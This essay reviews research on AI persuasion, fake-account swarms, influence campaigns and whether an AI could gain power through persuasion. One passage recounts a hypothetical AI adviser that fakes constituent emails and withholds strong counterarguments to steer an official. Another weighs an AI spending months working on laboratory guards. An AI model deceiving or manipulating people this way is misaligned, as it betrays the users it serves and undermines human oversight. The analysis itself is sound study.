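People often judge a claim by how many others seem to believe it. This is usually sensible, because people who looked into something separately are unlikely to all make the same mistake. But if they all heard it from one source, their agreement is no stronger evidence than that source alone.

Suppose a woman has no idea whether her town's new water plant has a fault, and puts the chance at 50%. She assumes that neighbours who comment online have each judged independently and are right 60% of the time. One comment reporting a fault should raise her estimate only to 60%. But each comment multiplies the odds of a fault by 1.5 (0.6 divided by 0.4), so ten comments multiply them by about 58 and raise her estimate to 98%, even if no single comment is persuasive. If one operator wrote all ten, and would have written them whether or not there was a fault,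 they are no evidence and her estimate should still be 50%.

A little suspicion would protect her. If she had allowed beforehand for even a 1% chance that one operator ran all the accounts, ten matching comments should make her only about 61% confident that the fault was real, because neighbours who are so often wrong would rarely all agree. An operator could get around this by having some accounts disagree. Seven comments reporting a fault and three denying it would still make a trusting reader 84% confident. Suspicion would also make it harder for ten real neighbours with a real warning to convince her.

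Experiments suggest that many people are closer to the trusting reader. In *The Illusion of Consensus*, Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019) had 240 people read invented news articles about Japan's economy. Some read one optimistic and one pessimistic article, and the others read four optimistic articles and one pessimistic one. When the four optimistic articles each cited a different expert, their readers were 15 points more confident, on a 100-point scale, that the economy would improve than people who had read only one of each. When all four cited the same expert, readers were still 13 points more confident, although most had noticed which experts the articles cited. Perhaps they assumed that four journalists would not all rely on a poor source. Yousif and colleagues therefore repeated the test with essays about a Swedish tax by students who could not have checked anything, and the corresponding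 increases were 12 and 11 points.

Repetition has limits. In *Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus*, Connor Desai, Ransom and colleagues showed people up to ten mock social media posts supporting genetically modified crops. Confidence rose at first whether the posts cited one expert or many, but then kept rising only for readers who saw new experts. A second experiment, with posts against the crops, had a similar result.

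This result is reassuring about a single source that repeats itself, but less so about swarms. Readers in the experiment could see the same expert's name on every post, but a swarm's accounts would all have different names. If people took those accounts for separate sources, each new one could keep adding to their confidence. The posts in the experiment cited academics, though, and people may find a crowd of unknown accounts less convincing.

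People also follow a group to fit in, and this can happen even when the group consists of AIs. In *Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (Song, Tan and colleagues, 2024), 94 people discussed social issues with one, three or five AI agents, with the same content in each case. Talking with several agents shifted opinions more than talking with one, and participants felt more pressure to agree. But five agents shifted opinions no more than three, and more people rejected their arguments and moved further from the agents' position, so an operator can add too many accounts.

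One simulation found that four hostile accounts had no reliable advantage over one when their targets saw the same number of hostile posts. In *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence*, Usman and Williamson (2026) had twelve AI agents discuss technology policy on a small artificial platform while the hostile accounts tried to sway them. The result suggests that a swarm's strength might come mostly from being able to post more. But Usman and Williamson say that their results don't predict how people would behave, and AI agents may care much less than people do about fitting in.

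*LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) gives another reason not to rely on such simulations. It compared AI stand-ins with 391 real people, who read three messages from their peers on each of several topics. The people's views hardly changed overall, apart from a slight move toward more balanced positions. This also weakens the case about swarms, because a few ordinary comments evidently don't change views much. A swarm would need larger numbers or months of contact to have more effect, and none of these experiments lasted long enough to test that.

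Weak influences can add up in principle. *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots* (Oda, Makovi and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which bots that each had little influence made up for it through persistence, good placement and numbers. In the paper's own experiment, an account that looked human and one that was plainly a bot gave Reddit users awards with a line of praise or news of a lottery win. The recipients posted no more afterwards than users who got nothing. A swarm would attempt far more than a single friendly message, but the result is a reason not to assume that every contact from a bot has an effect that more bots would multiply.

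### Where swarms would do less harm

Schroeder and colleagues call the harms conditional, and expect them especially where ranking systems, advertising markets and moderators reward coordinated messages of doubtful origin, and where platforms put engagement before authenticity. They think most social media companies currently put engagement first. Fake accounts raise the engagement figures that bring in revenue, and users have no reason to leave over fakes they can't recognise.

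A platform that drove its users away would lose that revenue, so its owners would have to step in at some point. According to the paper, they would probably try to balance engagement and stability rather than remove swarms altogether. The paper also argues that well-meaning swarms are unlikely to cancel out the malicious ones, because outrage and fear often spread further than civil messages and honest campaigners can't pose as someone's neighbour.

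The paper also describes opposing trends. People are growing more sceptical of unverified posts, moving to smaller communities and relying more on outlets that are accountable for what they publish. These habits would weaken synthetic consensus because people would give less weight to apparent agreement among strangers. But people in private groups may meet fewer who disagree with them, and users who fall back on follower counts and verification badges give more attention to celebrities and politicians. Some operators might even welcome exposure, since people who learn that many accounts are fake may start to doubt the real ones too.

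## The case that humans remain the bottleneck

An operator with ten thousand convincing fake accounts still needs people to read what they post. Sceptics about AI influence argue that propagandists lacked people who would pay attention, believe a stranger, pass the message on and then act on it, and that AI does not create more of those people. They accept that AI has made messages almost free, but say a shortage of messages never held propagandists back. Governments could already afford writers, and anyone with a photo editor could already fake a picture.

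The title of DiResta's essay, *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, names three achievements that news about AI propaganda tends to treat as one. A campaign can produce a lot of material without persuading anyone, and persuading some people brings no power unless enough of the right ones keep acting as the campaign wants. Investigators mostly see production. DiResta reports, for instance, that a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, part of a Russian state news network, used Claude to churn out articles, and that Iranian propagandists used it to plan the Supreme Leader's funeral. This saved them work, but it doesn't show that they persuaded anyone.

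Sceptics can accept that AI argues well. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, agrees that the latest models change people's minds in experiments, but calls this the "easy" part. Simon, who studies AI's effects on society at Oxford, thinks getting someone's attention is harder, and shifting a view the person already holds is harder still.

### Getting people's attention

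Suppose a man reads 200 posts a day. If AI lets everyone post ten times as much, he still reads 200, so the chance that he reads any particular post falls to a tenth of what it was. An operator gains a lot from AI while nobody else has it, but much less once everyone does.

Reaching people also costs money, even if the messages can be written cheaply. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter with a language model costs between $48 and $75, including the price of reaching people, compared with $100 by traditional methods. Even with that saving, a campaign would have to pay roughly $5 million to $7.5 million to persuade 100,000 voters.

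According to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Fears about the impact of generative AI on misinformation are overblown*, messages tailored to individual readers have had little effect on most recipients, who don't pay attention to them. A campaign also needs data about people and a way to reach the right ones, which a better text generator doesn't provide.

The best reply is that AI agents can hold many long conversations at once, and someone who scrolls past a stranger's post might still talk to a friendly chatbot for an hour.

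AI clearly has this capacity, but it is much less certain that people would give a stranger's agent their time, because the best evidence on AI persuasion comes from experiments in which researchers paid people to talk to a chatbot. Many people do talk to chatbots by choice, but they use products run by large companies, and a hostile operator would first have to get its messages into those products. Even then, the effect may be small. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla found in 2026 that eight weeks of covert persuasion by a chatbot moved opinions by only about one percentage point.

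### Getting people to believe a stranger

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues in his book *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are much less gullible than most of us suppose. Anyone who believed whatever they heard would have been easy to exploit, so he thinks humans evolved checks on what they are told, which he calls open vigilance. People compare a claim with what they already believe, weigh the reasons for it, and consider whether the speaker knows the subject and means them well. Mercier thinks these checks make people more likely to reject good information than to accept bad information, and that propaganda works mainly when it tells people what they were already inclined to think.

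An anonymous account does badly on most of these checks. If it tells a woman that her doctor is lying to her, she may enjoy the post, or even share it, and still take the pills the doctor prescribed, because she has years of experience with the doctor and none with the account.

But the checks depend on signs an operator can fake, such as agreement among people who seem not to know one another. Humans also developed their wariness among people they could meet again, so it may protect them less well against fake accounts posing as neighbours.

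Trust may also grow as people use AI. The forum post *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* describes a hypothetical state official with an AI adviser. After the official dismissed its concerns about an infrastructure bill, the state had to spend $40 million on emergency repairs and the official's approval rating collapsed. The AI spent hours helping to limit the damage, and the official learned to listen when it objects. Later, the AI spends a month arranging evidence to steer the official toward a particular decision. Some of the constituent emails demanding action are fake, and when the official asks for the case against the decision, the AI gives the weakest arguments it can find.

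The scenario is conjecture, but it fits Mercier's theory well. If people trust sources that have served them well, a useful AI will earn their trust, and the checks that protect them from strangers will then work in its favour. The official's staff and opponents could still object, as long as they didn't all rely on the same system. The official might also catch the AI in a lie and stop trusting it, but that would be too late if the AI needed only one decision.

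### Demand and distribution

*Misinformation reloaded?* (Simon, Altay and Mercier, 2023) argues that a flood of AI-generated misinformation would change little, because most people don't go looking for false stories. A fairly small group of people consumes most of the misinformation that already exists. They can already find more than they have time to read, and everyone else ignores what is there.

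They also argue that realistic fakes were possible long before generative AI, and that polish can make propaganda less convincing. A shaky phone video of a supposed ballot theft may look more authentic than a perfectly lit one.

The 2024 elections were an early test of these arguments. In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay (2025) conclude that the large effects many people had predicted did not happen, and that traditional sources of influence mattered far more. Their finding is weaker evidence about late 2026, because hardly anyone in 2024 had agents that could run whole networks of accounts.

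A campaign may not need people to want misinformation, either. An account could attract readers by posting about football for a year and mention a candidate twice in that time. Schroeder and colleagues expect swarms to settle into communities in roughly this way. This is a projection, but the tactic would get around weak demand for misinformation better than posting more false stories would.

Distribution is another obstacle, because politicians, celebrities and established media already have the audiences. Schroeder and colleagues agree that domestic parties and politicians are now major sources of disinformation. A newcomer must compete with them or get them to pass its message on.

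An Iranian operation tried to get past these gatekeepers by posing as a group of journalists. Mina (2026), in *Iran's Borrowed Faces*, describes an opinion column in a small Florida newspaper about what the war with Iran would mean for Americans. It was credited to Ervin B. Hoskins, supposedly a freelance writer but actually one of seven authors the operators had invented. The operators revised the English with ChatGPT and tried to place almost 100 articles in online publications under these names. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* exposed the scheme on October 8, 2026, along with a Russian one that used a fake think tank.

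The case supports both sides. The operators evidently thought a byline in a real newspaper was worth more than another thousand posts, as the sceptics would expect. But at least one editor accepted their work, and AI made it easier for them to write like native speakers. Daily Kos also carried articles under Hoskins's name, but it lets users post, so those articles need not mean that an editor was fooled. Newspaper publication is still only distribution, and doesn't show whether any reader changed their mind.

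Chatbots may themselves become gatekeepers. For example, the Council on Foreign Relations documented that chatbots repeated a false story about James Talarico, but we can only guess how much this affected voters.

### Russia's Twitter campaign in 2016

The Internet Research Agency's campaign before the 2016 US presidential election met several of these obstacles at once. Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) studied it in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* by linking people's survey answers to their Twitter feeds. The polling firm YouGov questioned 1,496 American Twitter users in April 2016 and again just before the election, then asked them afterwards how they had voted. The researchers collected 1.2 billion posts made over eight months by the accounts these people followed, and looked for posts from accounts that Twitter had identified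 as Russian.

About 63% of the respondents had at least one post from the Russian campaign in their feeds, which suggests around 32 million people across the country. But 1% of the respondents, or about 15 people, accounted for 70% of the exposures, and 10% accounted for 98%. In the last month, the median respondent's feed contained no Russian posts, and the average respondent's contained about four a day, alongside 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians.

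Schroeder and colleagues describe this result as 1% of users seeing 70% of the content, which is slightly different. An exposure is one appearance of a post in one person's feed, so a post that appeared in a thousand feeds counted as a thousand exposures. The figure measures how unevenly exposures were spread across users, not what share of Russia's posts the most exposed users saw.

The people most exposed were also among the least useful to persuade. Strong Republicans had about nine times as many Russian posts in their feeds as Democrats or independents, and most of them probably favoured Donald Trump already. Few people had sought the posts out. By election day, 75 to 80% of the exposures came through retweets, mainly from ordinary accounts that the respondents followed. The campaign therefore got some Americans to pass on its messages, but it still seems to have changed few minds.

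Eady and colleagues asked whether people with more Russian posts in their feeds had changed their views more between April and the election. The survey covered eight issues, such as a wall on the Mexican border, each on a scale from 0 to 100, as well as general ideology. They found no meaningful relationship between exposure to the posts and people's positions or how far apart they thought the candidates were. For 17 of the 18 measures, they could rule out a relationship larger than 0.2 standard deviations (the standard deviation measures how widely people's results vary). Modest effects remain possible. If the standard deviation were 25 points, for instance, they could have missed a shift of up to 5 points.

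They found no relationship with voting either. Their best estimate was that exposure had lowered Trump's vote by 0.18 percentage points, with a 90% range from a fall of 1.15 points to a rise of 0.78. These figures apply only to Twitter users, who made up about a fifth of American adults. If they voted at the same rate as everyone else, a 0.78-point switch among them from Hillary Clinton to Trump would have changed the national gap by about a third of a point (0.78 × 0.21 × 2, since each switch costs one candidate a vote and gives the other one). Trump won Wisconsin by 0.77 points, more than twice that, and Clinton would have needed other states as well.

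Political campaigns normally have small effects. Eady and colleagues cite a study of Hitler's speeches between 1927 and 1933 as an example of campaigning that changed few votes even in favourable conditions. The study also weakens the argument that an AI could do whatever the dictators did with words, because the dictators' words may have achieved less than their parties and allies did.

Eady and colleagues knew which posts had appeared in people's feeds, but not which ones people had read. Exposure was not random, so the people who received many of the posts may have differed from the others in ways that hid an effect. A small number of people had most of the exposure, so the result might also have been different with another audience.

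The study did not measure turnout separately, though people often cite it as finding no effect on turnout. One of its voting measures combined staying home with switching candidates and voting for a third party. The study also did not cover the hacking and leaking of emails, or Facebook, which about 3.5 times as many Americans used as Twitter. Eady and colleagues suggest that the campaign's largest effect may have been to convince Americans that it had worked, which gave them a reason to distrust the election result.

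Schroeder and colleagues reply that the campaign was limited by its reliance on people, who cost money, work slowly and can test only a few messages. AI would make such a campaign cheaper and faster, but Russian posts had already appeared in the feeds of tens of millions of people, so a lack of material was hardly the main problem. A swarm of AI agents would do better only if it reached undecided voters and held their attention while news outlets and politicians filled the same feeds. Agents that learn from people's reactions might manage this, but the evidence from 2016 doesn't show whether they would.

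### Getting people and institutions to act

People often believe things without acting on them. In 2016 a rumour spread online that a pizzeria in Washington was hiding a child-abuse ring connected to leading Democrats. Mercier points out that most people who accepted the story did not act as one would if children were really in danger. Some left the restaurant bad reviews. He thinks people hold many beliefs this way, and that counting believers leads us to overestimate the power of false stories.

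One man did act on the story, walking into the pizzeria with a rifle and firing it, though he hurt nobody. Sceptics see him as evidence that such stories rarely move anyone to drastic action, while people who worry about AI see him as the kind of rare person an AI would look for if it needed only a few helpers.

A few people are known to act on what they read online, but the idea that an AI could find *useful* ones this way is conjecture. Suppose that one person in a million would do something drastic for a stranger, and that one in 10,000 holds a job that matters to the AI's plan, such as guarding a laboratory. If the two are unrelated, only one person in ten billion meets both conditions, and Earth has fewer than ten billion people. An AI would do better to identify the guards and work on each of them for months. It would then need their attention and trust, so it would face the earlier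 obstacles again, although with far fewer people to win over.

Even a willing recruit usually works inside an institution with its own rules. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) put institutions at the centre of their argument. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world slowly and under human direction. They distinguish inventing AI methods from developing products and from people's decisions to use those products, and expect the largest effects to take decades. They describe a future in which people and organisations keep most of the control, and controlling AI becomes a growing part of many jobs.

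On this view, a more capable AI does not automatically become more powerful. Proponents of this view look for safety in institutions, incentives and regulation rather than only in the AI itself, according to *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, a commentary on their essay. An AI might know exactly how to run a bank's payments but be unable to move any money because the bank has not given it access. If it persuades a clerk to send the money, the bank may require a second signature, so the AI then has to persuade someone else who has been told to be suspicious.

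Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that AI will not do much better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. Many experiments can't test this because participants risk nothing by agreeing with a chatbot, whereas an employee who gives a stranger a password may lose their job.

*AI is not normal technology*, a reply from 2026, says events are already proving this prediction wrong. It cites an experiment in which GPT-4, given personal information about its opponents, was more persuasive than humans in most one-on-one debates. But people give up nothing by changing their minds in a debate, so the experiment doesn't test the prediction. The fundraising experiment that Simon mentions, in which chatbots raised more money than experienced campaigners, comes closer, but many donors are glad to have given. The reply also cites people who killed themselves or planned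 violence after long conversations with chatbots. Those people did act against their own interests. Their cases are a serious reason to worry about vulnerable users, but they don't show that an AI could reliably get a particular person to take a particular action.

The reply is more convincing about institutions. According to the reply, the most powerful people are rarely the cleverest, but they can hire clever people, and an AI could likewise hire people and other AIs. Its other point is that organisations are giving AI access without being tricked into it. The US armed forces already use AI widely, and many people let it answer their messages. Requiring a user to approve an agent's purchases is a check on the agent only if the user reads each request before approving it.

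Chess suggests why people might give up such checks. After losing to a computer in 1997, the world champion Garry Kasparov argued for years that a human and a computer together would beat the strongest computer alone. According to the reply, the human partner had become useless by about 2013. A company whose human approvers only slow its AI down will be tempted to remove them, especially if its competitors already have.

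But approvers do more than improve decisions. A bank asks for a second signature partly so that somebody is responsible if the money disappears, and the law can require a human signature even when the signer knows less than the machine. People already delegate routine work to AI, and this is well documented. Whether they would also hand over decisions that give lasting power depends on whether banks, armies and governments keep such rules when dropping them would save time and money.

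## Whether AI persuades better than people, and for how long

The three positions depend to different degrees on how well AI persuades. An AI trying to gain power through words alone would have to persuade at least slightly better than people, because many capable human persuaders already compete for the same listeners. Operators of AI swarms would need an AI only about as persuasive as an ordinary person, because they could run thousands of copies. People who think human decisions are the bottleneck can accept that AI persuades better, as Simon does. Experiments on persuasion could therefore seriously weaken the first position, but they can hardly refute the third.

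A 2023 analysis by Huang and Wang pooled 121 experiments with almost 54,000 participants and found that AI and people were about equally good at changing attitudes and behaviour, according to *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?*. Those experiments used much weaker systems than today's.

### AI against expert persuaders

*AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough recent comparison, covering 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. A revision from November 2026, titled *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, adds a follow-up survey. In three of the four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy, such as raising the state pension age, on a scale from 0 to 100. They then chatted for about 14 minutes with a person or an AI that argued for the policy, without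 knowing which it was, and rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The table gives each group's effect in points, compared with the control group.

| Persuader | Preparation | Shift in opinion (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | A week's notice, and typically about 10,000 conversations in their careers | 6.9 |
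| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | Three hours of live practice | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | About eight hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | Another eight hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 |
| AI | An instruction to argue with information | 12.9 |

The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policies and competed for prizes of up to £1,000, but the AI beat them by 4.6 points. When the researchers estimated each human persuader's effect separately, none did better than the AI's average.

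Forty-three debaters then came back to train against the AI that had beaten them. They could reread their old conversations, see how much each one had swayed the other person, and look up what the AI would have said at any point. After training, they made about 54% more claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only one point, which could easily be due to chance.

Limiting the AI's speed and reply length worked better. The debaters had taken about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, whereas the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers held the AI to about 51 words and 92 seconds per reply, it only tied with the coached debaters, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points, give or take 1.7.

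This result matters for social media because an account that poses as a person has to write like one. People would soon suspect an account that answered every comment within a second with 300 words, and participants did find the slowed AI more human. A swarm of disguised accounts would therefore have to give up most of the advantage AI showed in these experiments, though each of its thousands of accounts would still argue about as well as a coached debating champion. The full advantage is mainly available to chatbots that don't pretend to be human.

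The experiment also held the human persuaders back a little, because they couldn't paste in prepared text or type while they waited for a reply. A campaigner with a file of good answers might close some of the gap.

AI's lead over people also depends on the model. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues (2025) had people take a quiz while a human or AI partner tried to talk them into a right or a wrong answer. Quiz takers could earn a bonus for accuracy, and human persuaders for success. Quiz takers agreed with Claude 3.5 Sonnet 67.5% of the time and with human persuaders 59.9% of the time. The gap was wider when the partner argued for a wrong answer, at 45.7% against 35.4%. Another model, DeepSeek v3, beat the human persuaders only when it argued for wrong answers.

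Anyone who accepted a wrong answer reduced their own chance of a £10 bonus, so the quiz is some evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests. But the human persuaders had no training, the stakes were small, and people still resisted most of the AI's attempts to mislead them.

### Voters and campaign advertisements

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, tested AI on a harder subject, people's choice of candidate. Before the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, they had people talk with an AI that argued for one of the two leading candidates. The conversations changed people's preferences more than video advertisements usually do. Nature Asia (2025) notes that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so the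 effect didn't depend on surprise.

That comparison with advertisements was indirect, because their figures came from other experiments. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested advertisements and AI conversations together. Some participants watched a 30- to 60-second video arguing that illegal immigrants should be eligible for the lower college fees that state residents pay. Others discussed the same policy with one of four AI models. The video raised support by 13.5 percentage points and the conversations raised it by 20.3. On the minimum wage, the conversations had an effect of 13.6 points. A technical fault had replaced the minimum wage video with a blank page, so the researchers used an estimate from an earlier study, which came to 5.9 points after they adjusted for differences between the participants.

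The AI took up much more of people's time, however. In a typical conversation it wrote 614 words, which take over two minutes to read, not counting the time spent typing replies. The immigration video may well have been more persuasive per minute of attention. A campaign that gets only a few seconds of each voter's time would learn little from the AI's higher total effect.

### The number of claims

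Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues think the AI won because it gave people more information. They counted the checkable factual claims in each conversation. The AI normally made about 37, but only about 12 when the researchers slowed it down. Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers could no longer detect a difference in persuasiveness between AI and people.

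This is good evidence that the volume of the AI's replies matters, but weaker evidence that the facts in them do, because the limit on its replies cut both its words and its claims. People might also respond to an opponent who never seems to run out of answers, whatever those answers contain.

An AI's claims don't have to be true to persuade people. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models discuss 707 political issues with almost 77,000 people in Britain, and checked more than 466,000 of the models' claims. Telling the models to use facts and evidence raised the average persuasive effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points, but the most persuasive models became less accurate. For a version of GPT-4o from March 2025, 62% of claims were accurate under this instruction, compared with 78% under others.

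Conversations with more false claims were no more persuasive than others with the same total number of claims, so false claims do not seem to be what persuaded people. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Science News, "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth". Perhaps the models made false claims because they ran out of true ones when trying to make 25 claims in nine minutes. The researchers also told one model to invent information, which made it no more persuasive, but this was a weak test because its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points.

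People can't check 25 claims in the middle of a conversation, so a false claim may persuade them as much as a true one. An operator who doesn't care about the truth gains nothing by telling a model to lie, but also has no reason to correct its false claims.

Chen, Kalla and Le used the same instruction to argue with information and found that it made no difference on average. It helped Claude models and Grok but cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 to 11.0 points. In the transcripts, citing sources and numbers had no clear connection with persuasion. Urging people to do something, such as signing a petition or calling a state representative, had the strongest connection. The researchers did not assign these tactics at random, so this may be partly because models suggest petitions mostly to people who already seem to agree. Still, GPT-5's result is hard to explain if AI's advantage comes entirely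 from the number of claims it makes.

### Training, size and tailoring

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that other factors affected a model's persuasiveness more than its general ability did. If persuasiveness rose steeply with general ability, each new generation of models would be much more persuasive than the last, and whoever owned the largest model would have a great advantage.

| Change to the model | Extra shift in opinion (points) |
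|---|---|
| A newer version of GPT-4o of the same size, with different later training | 3.5 |
| Picking the most promising of several replies (freely downloadable models) | 2.3 |
| An instruction to argue with information | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computing power in the initial training | 1.6 |
| Information about the person | 0.4 |

The researchers trained a second model on more than 56,000 conversations to predict how far each possible reply would move someone. At every turn, the first model wrote at least 12 replies and the second chose which to send. This made a small downloadable model about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. An operator could therefore build a strong persuader without a large company's help or permission. When the researchers combined the most effective settings, they estimated an average effect of 15.9 points, or 26.1 points among people who initially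 disagreed.

These results fit the case about human operators better than the one about a superintelligence. The researchers estimate that a model trained with a hundred times as much computing power would gain only 3.2 points. But they extrapolated from a trend among existing models, all of which tried to persuade in roughly the same way, so the estimate doesn't show whether a much more capable AI would find a different way.

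The small gain from personal information is surprising, since many people expect AI to persuade by tailoring its arguments to each person. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found a similar result in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*. They had GPT-4 argue with Americans about immigration and about teachers' political views in the classroom. Some people read a single general message, and others read one tailored to their traits and beliefs. A third group debated with the AI over six turns, and a fourth was interviewed by the AI, which drew out their own reasons to change their minds. All four methods shifted opinions by roughly 2.5 to 4 points, and none of the other three was clearly better than the general message.

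*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* points out that tailoring relies on people responding differently to the same message. If a good argument about pensions moves a nurse and a banker by about the same amount, writing separate versions for them gains little. This weakens one part of Kokotajlo's forecast, that persuasion tools would learn which remarks change the minds of which kinds of people. But the models in these experiments knew only things like a participant's age, party and stated reasons, much less than a chatbot would know about someone who had confided in it for a year.

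The experiments disagree about whether conversation makes AI more persuasive. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that talking with GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written, a gain of 3.6 points. Argyle and colleagues found no clear gain, though their study could have detected one of two points. They used an older model and two of the most divisive subjects in American politics, so perhaps their participants had heard most of the arguments before. The question matters for social media because most people there would read an AI's post without replying to it. Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* that written messages alone can change people's views, even on polarised subjects such as a ban on assault weapons.

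### Getting people to give money

People can change their answer on an opinion scale without giving anything up, so Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues also tested whether AI could persuade people to give away money. They recruited 18 canvassers from Appco UK, a firm that had raised more than £820,000 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. Participants talked with a canvasser or with Claude Opus 4.6, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average donation by about 6 pence and the AI by about 17 pence.

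The AI's lead was large in relative terms, and the canvassers knew this charity well. But canvassers normally work in person, and in a text chat they couldn't use their faces or voices. Participants were also donating money they had only just received, to a cause few people object to, so the result may not carry over to acts that require a greater sacrifice.

### How quickly the effects fade

In September 2026, five to ten months after most of the conversations, the researchers asked the participants for their opinions again. The AI's average effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effects had also faded substantially. Participants in the charity experiment received a new £1 bonus, and the researchers could no longer detect any effect on how much they gave.

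Earlier experiments suggest that much of this loss happens quickly. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that 36 to 42% of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained after a month. Lin and colleagues found that about a third remained after more than a month. The fading then seems to slow down, and a small part of the change may last. About 15% of the effect remained after five to ten months, whereas only about 1% would be left after five months if 40% remained from each month to the next (0.4 to the fifth power is 0.01). This comparison is rough because the experiments used different models and issues.

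*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports an effect on moral judgments that had not shrunk after two weeks. About 50 people took part, too few to outweigh the larger experiments.

If an AI needs lasting influence, it matters a great deal that persuasion fades. When one conversation leaves a shift of two points, the AI has to keep talking to people or find a way other than argument to keep its influence over them. Fading matters much less when the AI needs only one decision. A vote still counts after the voter loses enthusiasm, and a password still works after the person who gave it away regrets it.

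An AI could also repeat its message, but nobody yet knows whether repeated political conversations would sustain the effect or add to it. In the ten-question quiz run by Schoenegger and colleagues, Claude's lead over human persuaders began at about 13 points and shrank by about one point with each question, because Claude became less persuasive and the humans did not. The decline came mainly from Claude's arguments for wrong answers, which suggests that people were learning when not to believe it.

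People learn to distrust an AI that is often wrong only if they can find out that it was wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave people five conversations with an AI adviser about puzzles in physics, probability and logic. When participants saw the right answer after each conversation, an adviser that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time, compared with 21% for one that had always been wrong. When they didn't see the answers, the always-wrong adviser still persuaded them 48% of the time, no less often than the always-right one.

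The two experiments' results may differ because some quiz takers already knew the answers and could catch the AI's mistakes, whereas Jones and colleagues chose puzzles that people usually found difficult. Political questions are often more like the puzzles, because nobody gives voters the right answer after they predict what a tax cut will do. People can learn from events, newspapers and opponents, but these sources are slower and often conflict.

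In another of their experiments, people followed AI advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65% of the time. The human advisers were fellow participants, so this doesn't show that anyone would prefer a chatbot to a doctor. But people tended to trust the AI from the start and lose that trust only when they saw it fail. If Mercier is right about open vigilance, we would expect them to be more cautious with an unfamiliar adviser.

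### Labels on AI-written messages

Many lawmakers want platforms to label AI-written material, partly so that readers will be more careful with it. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) tested such labels on 1,601 Americans. Everyone read an AI-written message about a policy, such as paying college athletes. Some were told that an expert AI had written it, some were told that a human policy expert had, and the rest saw no label.

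The messages shifted support by 9.74 points on average, and the label made no significant difference. Compared with no label, the AI label changed the effect by about a tenth of a point, give or take about two points. More than nine in ten people who saw the AI label believed it. They were no less willing to share the message.

Other experiments have found a bias against AI. In one described in the survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), people judged arguments with an AI label significantly less persuasive than identical arguments credited to humans. But people's judgment of an argument is a poor guide to whether it changes their minds, so a message can still persuade someone who thinks less of it because a machine wrote it.

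Gallegos and colleagues used unfamiliar policies on which few people had firm views, and they collected their data in July 2024, when people had less experience of AI. Their label also called the AI an expert, which is more flattering than any label a platform would put on a suspected fake account. People may care more about an AI's motives than about the fact that it is an AI. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026), ChatGPT's attempts to correct people's misconceptions about economics were less persuasive when people saw it as politically biased. A label saying who paid for a message might therefore reduce its persuasiveness more than a label saying that a machine wrote it.

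### Strangers who talk for pay

Almost all of these experiments paid people to take part, but payment doesn't fully explain why people kept talking. In the experiments by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, people could leave with their full fee after two turns, and on average they stayed for seven. They evidently didn't mind discussing politics with an AI once they had started, but this doesn't show whether they would start on their own. The covert chatbot that Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested had only about a tenth of the effect of one open conversation.

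The human persuaders were strangers to the people they talked to. That makes the comparison fair, but Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues acknowledge that the AI's lead may not hold against persuaders whom people already know and trust. They also note that speech might help human persuaders, though earlier research found that video persuades only slightly better than text.

The AI also had nobody arguing against it. In an election, the other side would answer its claims, perhaps with the same model. If two equally good persuaders reached the same voter, they might largely cancel each other out, and then an advantage of 4.6 points over a debating champion would help neither side much. The advantage would matter much more if only one side had the AI, or if the person was talking only to the AI.

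## Whether people meet and heed AI persuasion in daily life

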